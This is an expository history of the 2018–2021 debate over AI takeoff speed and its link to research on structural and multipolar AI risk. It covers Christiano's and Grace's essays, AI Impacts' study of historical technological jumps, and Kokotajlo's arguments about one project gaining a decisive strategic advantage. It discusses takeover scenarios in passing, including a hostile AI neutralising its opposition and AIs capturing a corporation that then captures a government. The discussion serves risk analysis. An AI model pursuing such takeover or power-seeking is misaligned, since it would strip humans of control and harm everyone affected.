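# Structural AI risk research and the shift to continuous takeoff views, 2018–2021

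## What the claim says and what the dates could show

AI safety research is the study of how to keep AI systems from causing serious harm, including human extinction. In the 2000s and early 2010s, only a few people worked on the most extreme risks. The best known were Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and Nick Bostrom, an Oxford philosopher whose book *Superintelligence* came out in 2014. Their central problem was alignment, meaning how to make a very capable AI pursue the goals its makers intend. They mostly considered one AI at a time, asking what a machine far more capable than humans would do to everyone else once a project had built it. *Superintelligence* and other works also discussed arms races between states, competition between companies and economies full of interacting AI systems, but most technical work did not address these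 topics.

One explanation, the takeoff explanation, is that AI safety research concentrated on single systems because its founders expected a fast local takeoff, a rapid rise in ability inside one project that leaves every rival behind. The economist Robin Hanson describes the standard version in *Foom Justifies AI Risk Efforts Now* ("foom" is the field's slang for such a takeoff). A small team, with resources that are tiny on a global scale, finds a big innovation in its AI's architecture. Performance jumps, and before long the team and its AI are more powerful than the rest of the world combined. Hanson has long doubted that this will happen, but he grants that if it might happen soon, people outside the project have more reason to worry now about controlling a rogue AI. Anyone who expects such a takeoff has an obvious reason to study one system, since only one would matter.

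Many researchers moved toward expecting more gradual progress sometime between 2018 and 2021. If the old belief was holding back work on risks from many interacting actors, that work should have grown once the belief weakened.

At least one person reasoned this way in public. In *What are the top priorities in a slow-takeoff, multipolar world?*, JP Addison (2021) wrote that for years his model had been one of "fast-takeoff and therefore a unipolar world", citing Bostrom in a footnote. By 2021 he was at least half-persuaded of a slower takeoff with several powerful actors, and had much less idea what to do about it. He worried less about solving alignment with full rigour on the first try, and much more about races to the bottom.

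The "therefore" in Addison's sentence depends on two links, both weaker than they look. For the takeoff explanation to hold, researchers' views of takeoff must shape how many actors they expect to end up powerful, and that expectation must shape what they choose to study.

### Speed, continuity and who pulls ahead

Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level, or economically important, to far beyond human ability. People use the word when discussing at least three separate questions.

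Speed is how long the period lasts. Owen Cotton-Barratt and Toby Ord (2014), in an essay for the Global Priorities Project, counted days, weeks or months as fast and years or decades as slow. According to *Superintelligence 6*, a set of reading-group notes on Bostrom's book, his slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries, his moderate one lasts months or years, and his fast one can be over in minutes. A five-year takeoff is therefore slow for Cotton-Barratt and Ord but moderate for Bostrom. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano later defined slow takeoff by economic growth, as one in which world output completes a doubling over four years before it first doubles in one year.

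A discontinuity is an advance that puts some measure of progress well above its past trend, and its size can be measured by the years of earlier progress it equals. In a continuous takeoff there are no such jumps, and slightly weaker systems precede each very powerful one. Continuity implies little about how long a takeoff lasts. *"Slow" takeoff is a terrible term for "maybe even faster takeoff, actually"* argues that a continuous takeoff might even be faster, because AI contributes to AI development throughout, whereas in a discontinuous takeoff nobody makes serious use of it for that purpose until near the end. In *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds*, Scott Alexander compares continuous progress to the face of Mount Everest, which is dangerous to ski down even though no point is much higher than the point a millimetre away. Tom Davidson's forecast, which Alexander was discussing, has AI going from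 a fifth of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to all of them in about three years, with significantly superhuman systems within another year.

The remaining question is whether one project pulls ahead. A project has a decisive strategic advantage if its lead is large enough for it to dominate the world. It might use that advantage to set up a singleton, a world order with a single decision-making agency at the top. An outcome is unipolar if one actor dominates and multipolar if several actors are powerful, though *Multipolar AI is Underrated* treats these as the ends of a spectrum, which seems right. Sources also differ on which actors to count. *The Polarity Problem* counts superintelligent AIs, while much of the older discussion counts the projects or states that own them.

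*Takeoff Speeds and Discontinuities*, a 2021 attempt to model the disagreement, treats three things as separate outputs: whether there is a jump around the arrival of high-level machine intelligence, how fast the economy grows afterwards, and whether comparably powerful systems become widespread. Any combination is possible in principle, but in practice the first two affect the third, as simple arithmetic shows.

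Suppose a leading project is six months ahead, and its rivals follow exactly the same path six months later. If takeoff lasts one month, the leader finishes five months before the rivals begin. During those five months, the leader has a superintelligence while its rivals have something like human-level AI. If takeoff lasts one year, the rivals are halfway through when the leader finishes. If it lasts five years, they are 54 months into a 60-month process, or nine-tenths of the way through. In general, when the lead *L* is shorter than the takeoff *T*, rivals have covered 1 − *L*/*T* of the path when the leader finishes.

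With a six-month lead, rivals are nine-tenths of the way through a five-year takeoff when the leader finishes, but the gap in ability depends on how ability grows. Suppose, purely for illustration, that takeoff multiplies ability a thousandfold at a steady exponential rate. The leader then finishes about twice as capable as its rivals in a five-year takeoff, and about thirty-two times as capable in a one-year takeoff. If the growth rate rises along the way, both gaps are wider. Katja Grace (2014), summarising Bostrom's chapter on decisive strategic advantage in *Superintelligence 7*, reports his similar point that under an accelerating takeoff, even a project that starts just behind may be far inferior when the leader reaches superintelligence. She also reports his estimate from historical cases that leading projects tend to be a few months to a few years ahead, so six months is a reasonable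 assumption.

Addison's "therefore" is reasonable if the lead is fixed, because a shorter takeoff then makes a single winner more likely. But the lead may change. In Grace's summary, Bostrom also lists how quickly ideas spread, whether governments regulate the leader or take its gains, and how easy it is to stay ahead once in front. Grace adds that an AI more capable than all of humanity could still fail to give anyone a decisive advantage, because its copies may work for different owners. This could happen if the developer sells the AI, as companies usually do with what they make.

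Christiano contributed a dissent to the same notes. He argued that new technologies normally diffuse because a small group with an advantage does best by selling or leasing it, and because even with the advantage it does further research more slowly than everyone else combined. A team with a billion-dollar budget would need something like a 10,000-fold rise in productivity to outcompete the world, which he thought conceivable but unlikely. He agreed with Bostrom that very fast changes in capability could give someone a decisive advantage, especially if they took the world by surprise, but he rejected the idea that AI would be exceptional without such changes. So Christiano, whose 2018 writing people most often credit with the change of view, had already linked continuity to many actors in October 2014.

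### One winner in a soft takeoff

In August 2019 Daniel Kokotajlo argued that even on Christiano's picture, one project could gain a decisive strategic advantage (DSA). In January 2021, in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, he improved the argument and withdrew part of it. He took "soft takeoff" to mean that AI will be like the Industrial Revolution but ten to a hundred times faster, and asked how large a lead would be enough to dominate the world.

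For much of history, he reasoned, a thirty-year lead in technology was probably not enough for a decisive strategic advantage, but during and after the Industrial Revolution it plausibly was. This suggests that the lead needed, measured in years, shrinks as progress speeds up. If it shrinks by a factor of ten to a hundred, thirty years becomes 3 to 0.3 years, and technological leads of that size are fairly common today. A project that began takeoff with such a lead and kept it for a few years could gain a decisive strategic advantage even if progress never jumped.

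Kokotajlo thought no country managed this in the nineteenth century because secrets leaked. Spies and copyists had decades to steal from an entire economy, while a single corporation in a soft takeoff would have to keep its secrets for only a few years or even months. He also thought a leader would attract talent and investment, and could lobby for rules that slowed its competitors.

The obvious objection is Christiano's point that a project hoarding its innovations forgoes the revenue from selling them, while rivals that sell theirs can spend the proceeds on catching up. Kokotajlo counted this among the forces that shorten a lead but thought the forces that lengthen it were at least as strong.

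He changed his mind when he noticed that he had confused two ways of measuring a lead, in ideas and in clock time. If two identical cars accelerate up a motorway ramp, one three seconds behind the other, the distance between them grows but the time gap stays at three seconds. This corresponds to the case where every project relies on its own discoveries. But if nine-tenths of the leader's new ideas come from public research, the effect is like a strong wind pushing both cars equally, as he put it. The leader's margin in ideas then grows only slightly while every project's pace rises steeply, so its margin in time shrinks sharply.

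A hypothetical example shows the mistake. If a project has 300 private ideas in a field that produces 100 a year, it has a three-year lead. When the field speeds up tenfold, the same ideas give it a lead of about three and a half months. Kokotajlo's own rule requires a three-year lead for a tenfold speed-up, so the project has only about a tenth of the lead it needs. He concluded that keeping a three-year lead throughout a soft takeoff would be almost as hard as stretching a three-year lead to thirty years during the twentieth century, at least for a project that produces only a small fraction of general progress.

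Part of the original claim holds under that condition. Kokotajlo still thought it would probably be enough if about 30% of the strategically relevant research happened inside one corporation at the start of a multi-year takeoff. Christiano had agreed that a major world power could pull ahead and eventually win a war easily, but he doubted that a company could. Kokotajlo replied that small entities often gain control of large ones. He had been imagining a corporation capturing the US government through lobbying and activism, perhaps after its own AIs had captured the corporation. One commenter argued that leaking and spying depend on people and institutions and may not speed up as much as the technology does, which would help hoarders. Kokotajlo agreed that this would be a factor but wasn't sure it was enough.

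On balance the correction favours Addison's inference, because the more widely progress is spread, the harder it is for anyone to get far ahead. But this tendency has large exceptions, and a researcher in 2020 could consistently have expected both gradual progress and a single winner.

### From expectations to research topics

The second link also has a problem, which Cotton-Barratt and Ord had explained in 2014. They argued that a slow takeoff would bring far more safety work from other people, perhaps hundreds of times as much as had gone before, because society would see the danger coming. Extra work today therefore matters most if takeoff is fast. They recommended focusing safety research on fast takeoff even while pushing for a slow one, and they thought the AI safety community had already "internalised" the point.

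This matters for the takeoff explanation because what the community chose to work on is poor evidence for what it believed. Someone who gives fast takeoff a 20% chance might still spend all their time on it, if that is where their effort counts. A drop in their estimate from, say, 60% to 20% could therefore leave their research unchanged.

In *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, Scott Alexander drew the opposite practical conclusion, that the slower the takeoff you expect, the less you should focus on getting every technical detail right in advance and the more you should focus on building the capacity to steer governments and companies. This is close to the takeoff explanation, stated as advice. But policy capacity is broader than research on interacting actors, and a person could follow the advice without doing any such research.

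Steve Byrnes, an alignment researcher who answered Addison, thought alignment work was a top priority whether there was a single winner or many actors. In either case, he said, one wants a low "alignment tax", meaning that a safe AI should cost little more to build than an unsafe one. A low tax helps a careful project win the race if there is a single winner, and it means each actor has to give up less for safety if there are many. He agreed that a world of many actors called for extra work of its own, and pointed to some, but in his view a change of mind about takeoff adds to the agenda without replacing it.

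### Structural risk and multipolar risk

Two families of research could count as the "missing" work, and it helps to keep them apart.

Structural risk arises from incentives and relations among actors, and one actor's accident or malice does not fully explain it. Remco Zwetsloot and Allan Dafoe introduced the term in a 2019 article. Jess Whittlestone and a co-author, in *Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, treat it primarily as a way of looking at risks. They use the analogy of an avalanche, where you can try to stop each hiker who might set one off or ask why the trails are so steep. An accident can also have a structural cause. Before the fatal Uber self-driving crash of 2018, engineers had disabled an emergency brake that they feared would make the car look overcautious next to competitors' vehicles.

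Whittlestone and her co-author distinguish cases where incentives lead people to build or use AI dangerously, as with Uber, from cases where AI changes the incentives around some other danger. For instance, even if no AI malfunctions and nobody intends harm, better data processing might let states find each other's hidden nuclear launchers, which would weaken the threat of retaliation that deters a first strike.

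Multipolar risk comes from having several powerful actors, whether AI systems or the people and states that deploy them. It overlaps heavily with structural risk. Competing firms that hand more and more control to AI, because refusing would put them out of business, are an example of both. But a deliberate attack by one of several AI-armed states is a multipolar risk caused mostly by malice. More important here, structural causes can also lead to a unipolar outcome. Laboratories in a race could each skimp on tests because the others do, until one of them produces an AI that takes over the world. Someone who believes in fast local takeoff has good reason to study that race, since a winner-takes-all prize makes it fiercer.

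The takeoff explanation is most plausible for work on worlds where many AI systems coexist long term, and much weaker for work on races and incentives before takeoff. Counting the two kinds of work together could easily mislead.

### Rival explanations and the traces they leave

Suppose structural and multipolar work did grow between 2018 and 2021. At least four accounts could explain it, and they leave somewhat different traces.

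| Account | Dates | Citations | Stated reasons | If views swing back toward fast local takeoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Takeoff views caused the work | Little before 2018; authors change their minds about takeoff first and their topic second | New work cites the case for gradual takeoff and uses it as a premise | "I no longer expect one winner" | The work loses people and share, after a lag |
| Structural concerns came first | A substantial body of work before 2018, by people who kept going | Arms control, economics, international relations; takeoff essays appear late or never | War, racing, bad incentives | Little changes |
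| A common cause produced both | Both shifts follow some outside development, in either order | Both literatures cite that development more than each other | The way AI is actually being built, or who is building it | The work tracks the outside development, whatever takeoff views do |
| The whole field grew | Every topic grows at about the same time; the structural share stays flat | No special pattern | Jobs, funding, general interest | Little changes, unless the field itself shrinks |

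The common-cause account is easy to underrate. Byrnes suspected Addison of lumping together three ideas that people often hold together: slow takeoff with many actors, AGI built from familiar deep-learning methods, and AGI arriving soon. If visible progress in deep learning made people believe all three at once, a researcher might change topic because they now expected AGI soon or from familiar methods, while sincerely reporting a change of mind about takeoff. Several companies training similar systems in public could also be a more direct common cause, by making both gradual progress and a crowded field look more likely in the same year.

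The dates could weaken the claim more than they could support it. If much of the structural work came before the change of view, the takeoff explanation is in serious doubt, at least in its strong form. The opposite order seems more helpful, but it counts only against the account in the second row and is consistent with the other three.

The dates are also imprecise. Kokotajlo published his argument in August 2019, noticed the flaw in it a few months later, and corrected it publicly in January 2021. In a window of about four years, a delay of up to a year or so between changing one's mind and saying so could reverse the apparent order of two events. Influence can also run the other way, since someone who spends a year thinking about markets and rival states may come to find a lone runaway project harder to believe in.

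Citations and stated reasons are better evidence of cause than dates are, but they also have limits. People cite work out of courtesy or to please particular readers, and they make their own histories neater than they were. Addison's post is better evidence than a later recollection would be, because he wrote it while changing his mind, but he was asking others what to work on and had no research programme yet. The swing back in the last column would be the closest thing to an experiment, but it may be hard to find. Steven Byrnes reports in *Foom and Doom 1* that the vast majority of alignment researchers regard the old single-system scenario as somewhere between extraordinarily unlikely and already falsified.

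Researchers who came to expect gradual takeoff but kept studying single systems count against the explanation, as do those who expected fast takeoff but worked on AI races all along. These may be the most useful cases. If both groups are large, takeoff views were at most one influence among several, regardless of the order of publication.

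## The 2018 takeoff essays and the study of past technological jumps

On 24 February 2018 Paul Christiano, then at the AI company OpenAI, published the essay "Takeoff speeds". The same day Katja Grace, who led a small research group called AI Impacts, published *Will AI see sudden progress?* (2018). She noted that Christiano had had "basically the same idea at the same time". Others had argued for gradual progress before them. Scott Alexander's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* describes Christiano's essay as revisiting some of Robin Hanson's old arguments and adding new ones. AI Impacts had already been publishing research on past technological jumps since the end of 2014.

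### Merely powerful AI before incredibly powerful AI

Christiano thought people disagreed less about superintelligence than about the years before it. He expected very powerful AI to come before incredibly powerful AI, probably by years. The first might raise world economic growth to 50% a year and the second to 100%. On the fast-takeoff view, as he described it, growth goes from 3% a year to 3,000% without stopping at 30%.

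He argued that a worse version of something is easier to build than a good one, and that a somewhat worse AGI (artificial general intelligence, an AI with roughly the full range of human mental abilities) would have almost as big an effect as a good one. So somebody would build the worse one first, and it would transform the world before the better one existed. He thought this reasoning had a great historical track record, with nuclear weapons as the biggest exception.

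To make the claim testable, he defined slow takeoff in terms of world output, which must complete a four-year doubling before the first one-year doubling. At 3% annual growth, output doubles in about 23 years, while doubling in four years requires annual growth of about 19%. The two invented growth paths below both start from an output of 100.

| Year | Path A: growth | Path A: output | Path B: growth | Path B: output |
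|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3% | 103 | 3% | 103 |
| 2 | 5% | 108 | 3% | 106 |
| 3 | 10% | 119 | 3% | 109 |
| 4 | 16% | 138 | 3% | 113 |
| 5 | 22% | 168 | 3% | 116 |
| 6 | 30% | 219 | 3% | 119 |
| 7 | 45% | 317 | 10% | 131 |
| 8 | 70% | 540 | 50% | 197 |
| 9 | 100% | 1,079 | 200% | 591 |

Path A meets the definition because output doubles between the end of year 2 and the end of year 6, before the first one-year doubling in year 9. Path B fails because its best four-year stretch before year 9 only takes output from 113 to 197. Its growth did pass through 10% and 50% on the way up, but meeting the definition depends on how long that intermediate growth lasts. Path A is still fast in the everyday sense, since the economy grows more than tenfold in nine years.

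Christiano said that a slower takeoff means faster progress, because AI has a larger effect on the world sooner. Eliezer Yudkowsky, in *Comments on "Takeoff Speeds"* (2021), called this framing disingenuous, because people who expect a slow takeoff usually expect the large effects to come later, counting from today. Each is right about a different comparison, since a slow takeoff brings more change before superintelligence if the date superintelligence arrives is fixed, but may bring the change later if the starting point is fixed instead.

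AI Impacts looked for precedents for a fast takeoff in this sense in *Precedents for economic n-year doubling before 4n-year doubling* (2020). It generalised Christiano's rule to ask whether world output had ever doubled in some number of years without having already doubled in four times as many. The group found two apparent cases. Output doubled in the thousand years before 3000 BC, having never before doubled in as few as four thousand. It also doubled between 10,000 BC and 4000 BC, around the beginning of agriculture, with no record of an earlier doubling within 24,000 years. The estimates for such remote periods are sparse, but they suggest that fast takeoffs have occurred in economic history, though rarely. According to Alexander, Christiano still gave a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance several years later.

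### Chimps, missing ingredients and self-improvement

Most of "Takeoff speeds" responds to arguments for expecting a jump. Christiano thought the best one came from human evolution. Humans and chimpanzees are close relatives with similar brains, but only humans build power stations. If AI develops the same way, the last system before AGI might have as little economic use as a chimp, and the next one could overwhelm everybody.

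Christiano replied that chimps are nearly useless because nothing optimised them to be useful. Evolution selected for the short-term reproductive success of individuals, and the ability of human groups to develop technology was almost an accidental side effect. A trait can change abruptly when nothing is selecting for it. AI developers will try to make every system useful, so the AI at the chimp stage will be very different from a chimp. He thought such an AI would almost certainly be enough for a decisive strategic advantage if it appeared in the world of 2018.

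A reader raised a harder version of the objection with Christiano, noting that average people have brains about the size of the mathematician John von Neumann's but are much worse at making technology. Christiano thought his reply still applied, though less strongly, because evolution came closer to selecting humans for technological aptitude than it did chimps. In *Are there simple changes to chimps (or other animals) that would make them much better at accumulating culture?*, a later exchange about the same argument, one participant stressed that the argument does not require human designers to be cleverer than evolution. They only have to select for usefulness instead of fitness, and culture improves usefulness even where it does little for immediate fitness.

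Yudkowsky answered that evolution could produce humans by accident only because a small change to a chimp-like design can make it far more general, and that such changes exist whatever the designer is aiming for. He accepted that gradient descent, the trial-and-error adjustment developers use to train modern AI, might follow a somewhat smoother path, but saw no reason to assume that AI would avoid an abrupt jump until shallower systems had doubled the economy.

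The chimp comparison is weaker evidence for a jump than it first appears, but this does not establish smooth progress. Christiano needs the track record of other technologies to support that claim.

Christiano also considered the idea that AGI awaits some missing ingredient, or "secret sauce". He thought single decisive ingredients were uncommon in the history of technology, and that past AI applications had depended relatively little on key insights. He asked in the essay for historical examples, and Yudkowsky offered fission weapons, the Wright brothers' aeroplane and several AI systems, including AlphaFold 2, the DeepMind program whose accuracy at predicting protein structures astonished specialists. Yudkowsky also asked where to find the earlier company that had 95% of Jeff Bezos's ideas and now has a tenth of Amazon's market value.

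Christiano made a related argument about universality, the point at which an AI can keep learning without any fixed limit. If universality is so valuable, he reasoned, designers will accept slower or more expensive systems to reach it as early as possible, so the first universal systems will be weak. Yudkowsky found this very plausible, but it leaves open how long the systems would stay weak once somebody put a hundred times as much computing power into the design.

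Christiano replied that AI that is mediocre at self-improvement will precede AI that is great at it. Yudkowsky compared self-improvement to a nuclear pile, where each neutron causes on average some number of further neutrons and the outcome depends on whether that number is above or below one. A pile that starts with a million neutrons will have about 45 after 10,000 generations if the multiplication factor is 0.999, and about 22 billion if it is 1.001. Grace (2015), in *AI and the Big Nuclear Discontinuity*, had already pointed out that this analogy concerns the sudden change in a single pile as its builders add material, not the historical jump in the power of explosives.

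The pile shows how a gradual change in a design can produce an abrupt change in its behaviour, but it doesn't indicate how long AI research would spend near the threshold. Christiano's "before" doesn't either. Yudkowsky complained that readers were meant to take it to mean "five years before" when the argument was equally consistent with five days.

Christiano had an economic reason for expecting the longer interval. He argued that if someone can raise enough money to train an AGI that could take over the world, then six months earlier someone could almost certainly have raised half as much to train one that would merely transform it, and collected half a year of enormous profits. This is persuasive if half the spending buys a large part of the ability, but it fails if ability jumps at some level of spending between the two sums. The two men's original disagreement was about whether such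 a jump exists.

### Whether output is the right measure

At the end of 2020, Daniel Kokotajlo objected to using economic growth as the yardstick. He argued that what matters for safety is the point of no return, when people lose most of their ability to reduce the risk from AI. Advances in AI could cause both that point and faster growth, each after a delay, but he saw little reason for the two delays to match. A hostile AI only has to neutralise its opposition, while faster growth depends on businesses worldwide adopting new products.

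He cited European conquest as his precedent. By 1700 European powers directly ruled most of the Americas, the Philippines and the East Indies, and dominated the oceans, yet world output was apparently still on the trend it had followed since antiquity. Growth really picked up around 1850. He admitted that the analogy was far from perfect, but it shows that power can change hands on a global scale before output figures show any change.

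He also described two futures in which Christiano's test gives the wrong answer. In one, AI products take years to spread. Everyone can see AI advancing, several powerful actors have it and there are plenty of warnings, but a takeover happens before economic growth has accelerated. Growth then jumps from 3% to 300%, so the takeoff counts as fast. In the other, a government requisitions the main computing centres and scales up an existing design into a human-level AGI that costs $10,000 per hour of thought. The AGI can neutralise its opposition quickly, but it is so expensive that the economy still doubles over four years before it doubles in one, so the takeoff counts as slow.

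Kokotajlo proposed calling a takeoff slow to the extent that the period before the point of no return has warning shots, awareness of the risk, varied AI systems, several powerful actors and a generally crazy world. This definition may be closer to what people care about, but it makes the takeoff explanation harder to test, because having several powerful actors becomes part of what "slow" means.

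By Kokotajlo's account, Christiano still expected growth to accelerate first, since companies would develop AI products much faster than past products and could deploy them in the months or years before substantially better systems arrived. Yudkowsky thought regulation and bureaucracy would prevent that. He said scientists can already design a vaccine in a day, and the rest of the development time is spent on procedure. He expected output to stay on trend until the world ended abruptly. Tom Davidson's later takeoff report for Open Philanthropy, a funder of AI safety research, avoids part of the difficulty by measuring the share of cognitive tasks that AI could readily automate, whether or not anyone has automated them yet.

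### The AI Impacts list of arguments

Grace's essay introduced a longer AI Impacts page, *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* (2018), which the group published the day before and last updated in May 2020. The page starts from the claim that large jumps are very rare in technology generally, then examines whether AGI has some feature that makes one more likely.

| Argument for a jump | Main reply | Verdict |
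|---|---|---|
| Humans achieve far more than closely related species | Evolution was not selecting for the things humans are good at, and language and group learning may explain much of the gap | Weak, though further research could change this |
| Small increases in brain size seem to bring large gains, so extra hardware might too | Developers would already be using as much hardware as was worthwhile | Weak, for the same reasons |
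| AI that improves AI creates a feedback loop | Such loops are common and very rarely come to dominate the world | The reply prevails for now |
| Intelligence may need only one simple algorithm | People have invented many simple things, and jumps are still rare | Weak |
| One AGI can quickly become many copies | The copies replace many copies of slightly worse software | Confused, unless something else has already caused a jump |
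| Training an AI takes much more computing than running it, so its makers could run a huge number at once | Again, they replace slightly worse systems | Weak, but there may be a stronger form |
| AGI might start high on some measure where nothing had made progress before | An important measure nearly always has a broader one behind it, with earlier progress | Unlikely |
| DeepMind's game-playing program AlphaZero was itself a jump | One case would say little about where to expect another | Not investigated |

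The page also considers the argument that machines' skills will be uneven, so a machine that matches humans where they are strongest will be far better than them elsewhere. A self-driving car that is safe enough for every road, for instance, might be superb at noticing bicycles. AI Impacts replies that this should happen whenever one kind of process replaces another, and that people can usually combine new technology with human work instead of replacing humans all at once. For example, drivers used computers to navigate long before cars could drive themselves.

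Several replies in this table amount to saying that other technologies share the supposedly special feature and rarely jump. Those replies would be much weaker if jumps were common. AI Impacts called the matter an open question, and Grace wrote that many people who had thought hard about it gave local takeoff a substantial probability, "so I am probably missing things".

### Counting jumps in 38 trends

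AI Impacts began studying the base rate of technological jumps well before either essay. It dated its case study of nuclear weapons 31 December 2014 and first published *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015) on 2 February 2015. The group published its methods in June 2019 and its main results in April 2020. In the 2018 list of arguments, it mentioned only around five verified examples of jumps larger than about ten years of progress, so the base rate behind that list was provisional.

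AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* describes how researchers collected around ninety suggestions of technologies whose progress might have jumped, by asking on Facebook and Quora, offering a bounty, and searching Google Images for abrupt-looking graphs. They then looked for measures with usable historical data. For the cotton gin, they could consider how much cotton one worker cleaned per day or the cost of cleaning a dollar's worth of cotton. They left about fifty suggestions unexamined or unfinished.

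For each new data point they asked what the earlier trend would have predicted. They generally treated trends as linear or exponential, leaning towards exponential in ambiguous cases, and took the average rate between the first and last points of the relevant period. If progress seemed to have entered a faster phase, they waited for two fast points in a row before starting a new trend. The size of a jump is then

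jump in years = (progress since the last point ÷ past progress per year) − years elapsed.

In their example, a measure had been rising by 2 a year and stood at 600 five years ago. It now stands at 800. The 200-unit gain would have taken 100 years at the old rate but took five, so the jump is 95 years. Subtracting the elapsed time means that a sudden return to the old trend after a century of stagnation does not count as a jump.

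The researchers examined 38 trends in about 21 areas. They counted jumps of at least ten years as substantial and those of at least a hundred years as large. Some trends were so noisy or short that a big departure from them was unsurprising, so Grace also judged which jumps clearly broke an established trend and called these robust.

| | At least 10 years | At least 100 years | Robust, at least 10 years | Robust, at least 100 years |
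|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jumps | 88 | 39 | 20 | 14 |
| Trends with at least one | 20 | 15 | 16 | 12 |
| Events responsible | 63 | 29 | 15 | 10 |

There are fewer events than jumps because one event can disrupt several trends. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) describes the ten events in the last column: the Pyramid of Djoser, the steamship Great Eastern, the first two working transatlantic telegraph cables, the first non-stop transatlantic flight, the George Washington Bridge, nuclear weapons, the Paris Gun of the First World War, the first intercontinental missile and a high-temperature superconductor. The list is odd because it omits penicillin and the printing press but includes the Great Eastern, which was so large that its owners never filled its holds.

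Nuclear weapons are the usual example of a technological jump. Over about a thousand years, the best explosives went from half as effective as TNT by weight to about twice as effective, which is two doublings, or one every 500 years. The first nuclear weapons were about 4,500 times as effective as TNT. That is a little over eleven further doublings, which would have taken some 5,600 years at the old pace. AI Impacts' *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives* (2014) uses fuller data and puts the jump at about 7,000 years. If the earlier trend was linear rather than exponential, the rough figures above give about three million years. The jump is enormous either way, but its size in years depends heavily on the curve one fits to past progress.

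Whether the Great Eastern counts as a jump depends almost entirely on the choice of curve. The ship was about 400 years ahead of a linear or exponential trend. But warship sizes had been growing faster than exponentially, and it was only 11 or 13 years ahead of that steeper curve.

The transatlantic flight of 1919 bears more directly on the dispute between Christiano and Yudkowsky. Aeroplanes had been getting faster and flying further for years, but this didn't affect the speed record for crossing the Atlantic until one could fly some 1,600 miles without stopping. When Alcock and Brown crossed, they averaged about four times the speed of the fastest liner. Grace calculates that if the Wright brothers' machine of 1903 had had the range, it would have been only about six years ahead of the ships. Steady progress in speed and range therefore produced a jump in the crossing record once range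 passed a threshold. Yudkowsky expects similar jumps in AI, with a system's usefulness or danger depending on whether it can do a whole task. Grace adds that the similar jump from long-range missiles was predictable for anyone watching rocket speeds, which offers some hope of advance warning.

### Applying the record to AI

AI Impacts looked for trends likely to contain jumps, so the study can't show how common jumps are in technology at large, and AI Impacts didn't claim that it could. The finding that 12 of 38 trends had a large, robust jump is something like an upper bound, but a loose one, because the researchers examined some trends only over short periods and may have missed jumps outside them.

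Even with a perfect sample, the frequency of jumps could be measured against time or against total progress. On average, each trend had about one large robust jump per thousand years, which gives a 3% chance of one in a given thirty-year period. But about 14% of all the progress in an average trend came in such jumps. If AI makes an unusually large amount of progress in a few decades, the 14% figure seems more relevant, and it is much less reassuring. Neither figure shows whether a jump would occur at the particular stage that matters for taking over the world.

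The frequency of jumps also varied with the type of measure. Grace found an average of 4.6 jumps per trend among 16 features of products, such as the size of ships, compared with 0.7 among the other 22 measures. Nuclear weapons jumped in power per kilogram but were not clearly an improvement in destruction per dollar. AI Impacts' *Were nuclear weapons cost-effective explosives?* suggests that progress may be smoother on the things people care about most, because they search hard for improvements and find plenty of small ones. This is close to Christiano's reply about chimps, and it is the best support for him in the data. However, the researchers noticed this pattern in a small, hand-picked collection, and Grace still listed whether directing more effort at a measure makes jumps less likely as an unanswered question.

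The two AI trends in the study were smooth. The rating of the best chess program never jumped ahead by ten years' worth of progress between 1984 and 2018. AlexNet, the 2012 image-recognition network that helped start the deep learning boom, was at most a few years ahead of its trend, but that trend was based on only two years of competition results. Two cases are weak evidence, and chess ratings measure a much narrower ability than general intelligence.

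Some features of nuclear weapons made a jump more likely. They used a newly discovered source of energy, and even physicists generally thought them impossible until a few years beforehand. Governments then spent heavily as soon as they took the possibility seriously. By 2018 people had been trying to build AI for decades, so they were less likely to discover so late that it was possible at all, though they could still discover late how to do it well.

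The main body of data came two years after the essays, and it moved Grace slightly away from the continuous view. She concluded in April 2020 that large jumps were "more common than I thought previously", though still not that common. Her early searches had often disappointed her, which she had taken as evidence that jumps were rare, but she later found many where she wasn't particularly looking.

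She also noticed changes in the trends' growth rates, which matter for takeoff. Fifteen of the 38 trends had at least one relatively sharp change, and in fourteen of those a sharp change coincided with a jump. The record temperature for superconductors, for example, rose by 0.41 degrees a year before the 1987 discovery and by 5.7 degrees a year after it. She warned that this was a quick observation that needed checking.

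In an analysis that circulated around 2020, Ben Garfinkel, a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, distinguished two claims in the classic arguments for AI discontinuities. The first, sudden emergence, is that highly capable AI will appear abruptly, without slightly weaker systems before it. The second, explosive aftermath, is that progress will become extremely rapid once such AI exists. People had often used "discontinuity" for both. The AI Impacts study measures something like sudden emergence. The self-improvement argument mainly supports explosive aftermath, and AI Impacts conceded that a fast enough feedback loop would not strictly be a jump, though it might look like one from outside.

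A person can expect advanced AI to emerge gradually and still expect explosive growth afterward. Christiano more or less held both views, since his slow takeoff ends with world output doubling in a year.

### One group taking over, or many actors

Both authors considered from the start whether there would be a single winner. Grace opened her essay by asking whether advanced AI would let "some small group of people or AI systems take over the world". She thought this could happen without a sudden jump, but was less likely to. Her group's study of past technological jumps listed among its interests the share of world wealth a single entity might come to hold.

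In its list of arguments, AI Impacts also explained that a discontinuity makes it easier for one party to gain a decisive strategic advantage, and that such an advantage arguably requires a large discontinuity. It concluded that the importance of planning for that outcome depends on how likely a discontinuity is. This turns the takeoff explanation's reasoning into advice about what to work on. The advice dates from February 2018, or from May 2020 at the latest if the group added it in revision.

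Christiano wrote that in a fast takeoff, whoever builds AGI first has a decisive strategic advantage. In a slow takeoff, other actors will already have systems nearly as good, so a group that handicaps its own AI for safety won't be able to do anything decisive with it. The world must then either coordinate to avoid deploying AI that is hard to control, or find alignment methods that let safe AI compete with unsafe AI. He thought coordination would be both more necessary and more feasible in a slow takeoff than in a fast one, and that policy proposals and institutions should be ready for that period.

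Christiano's essay, the text most closely associated with the change of view, does argue from takeoff to a different set of priorities, and several readers reported that it shifted their views. But only one of those priorities, coordination between developers, points towards structural work, because it is a problem about many actors. The other, competitive alignment, is a technical problem that a researcher can study one system at a time, where rivals matter only because they limit how much a developer can sacrifice for safety. Christiano's own research at OpenAI was on alignment, and he didn't publish his account of how a gradual takeoff might go wrong until March 2019.

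## How far opinion on takeoff moved

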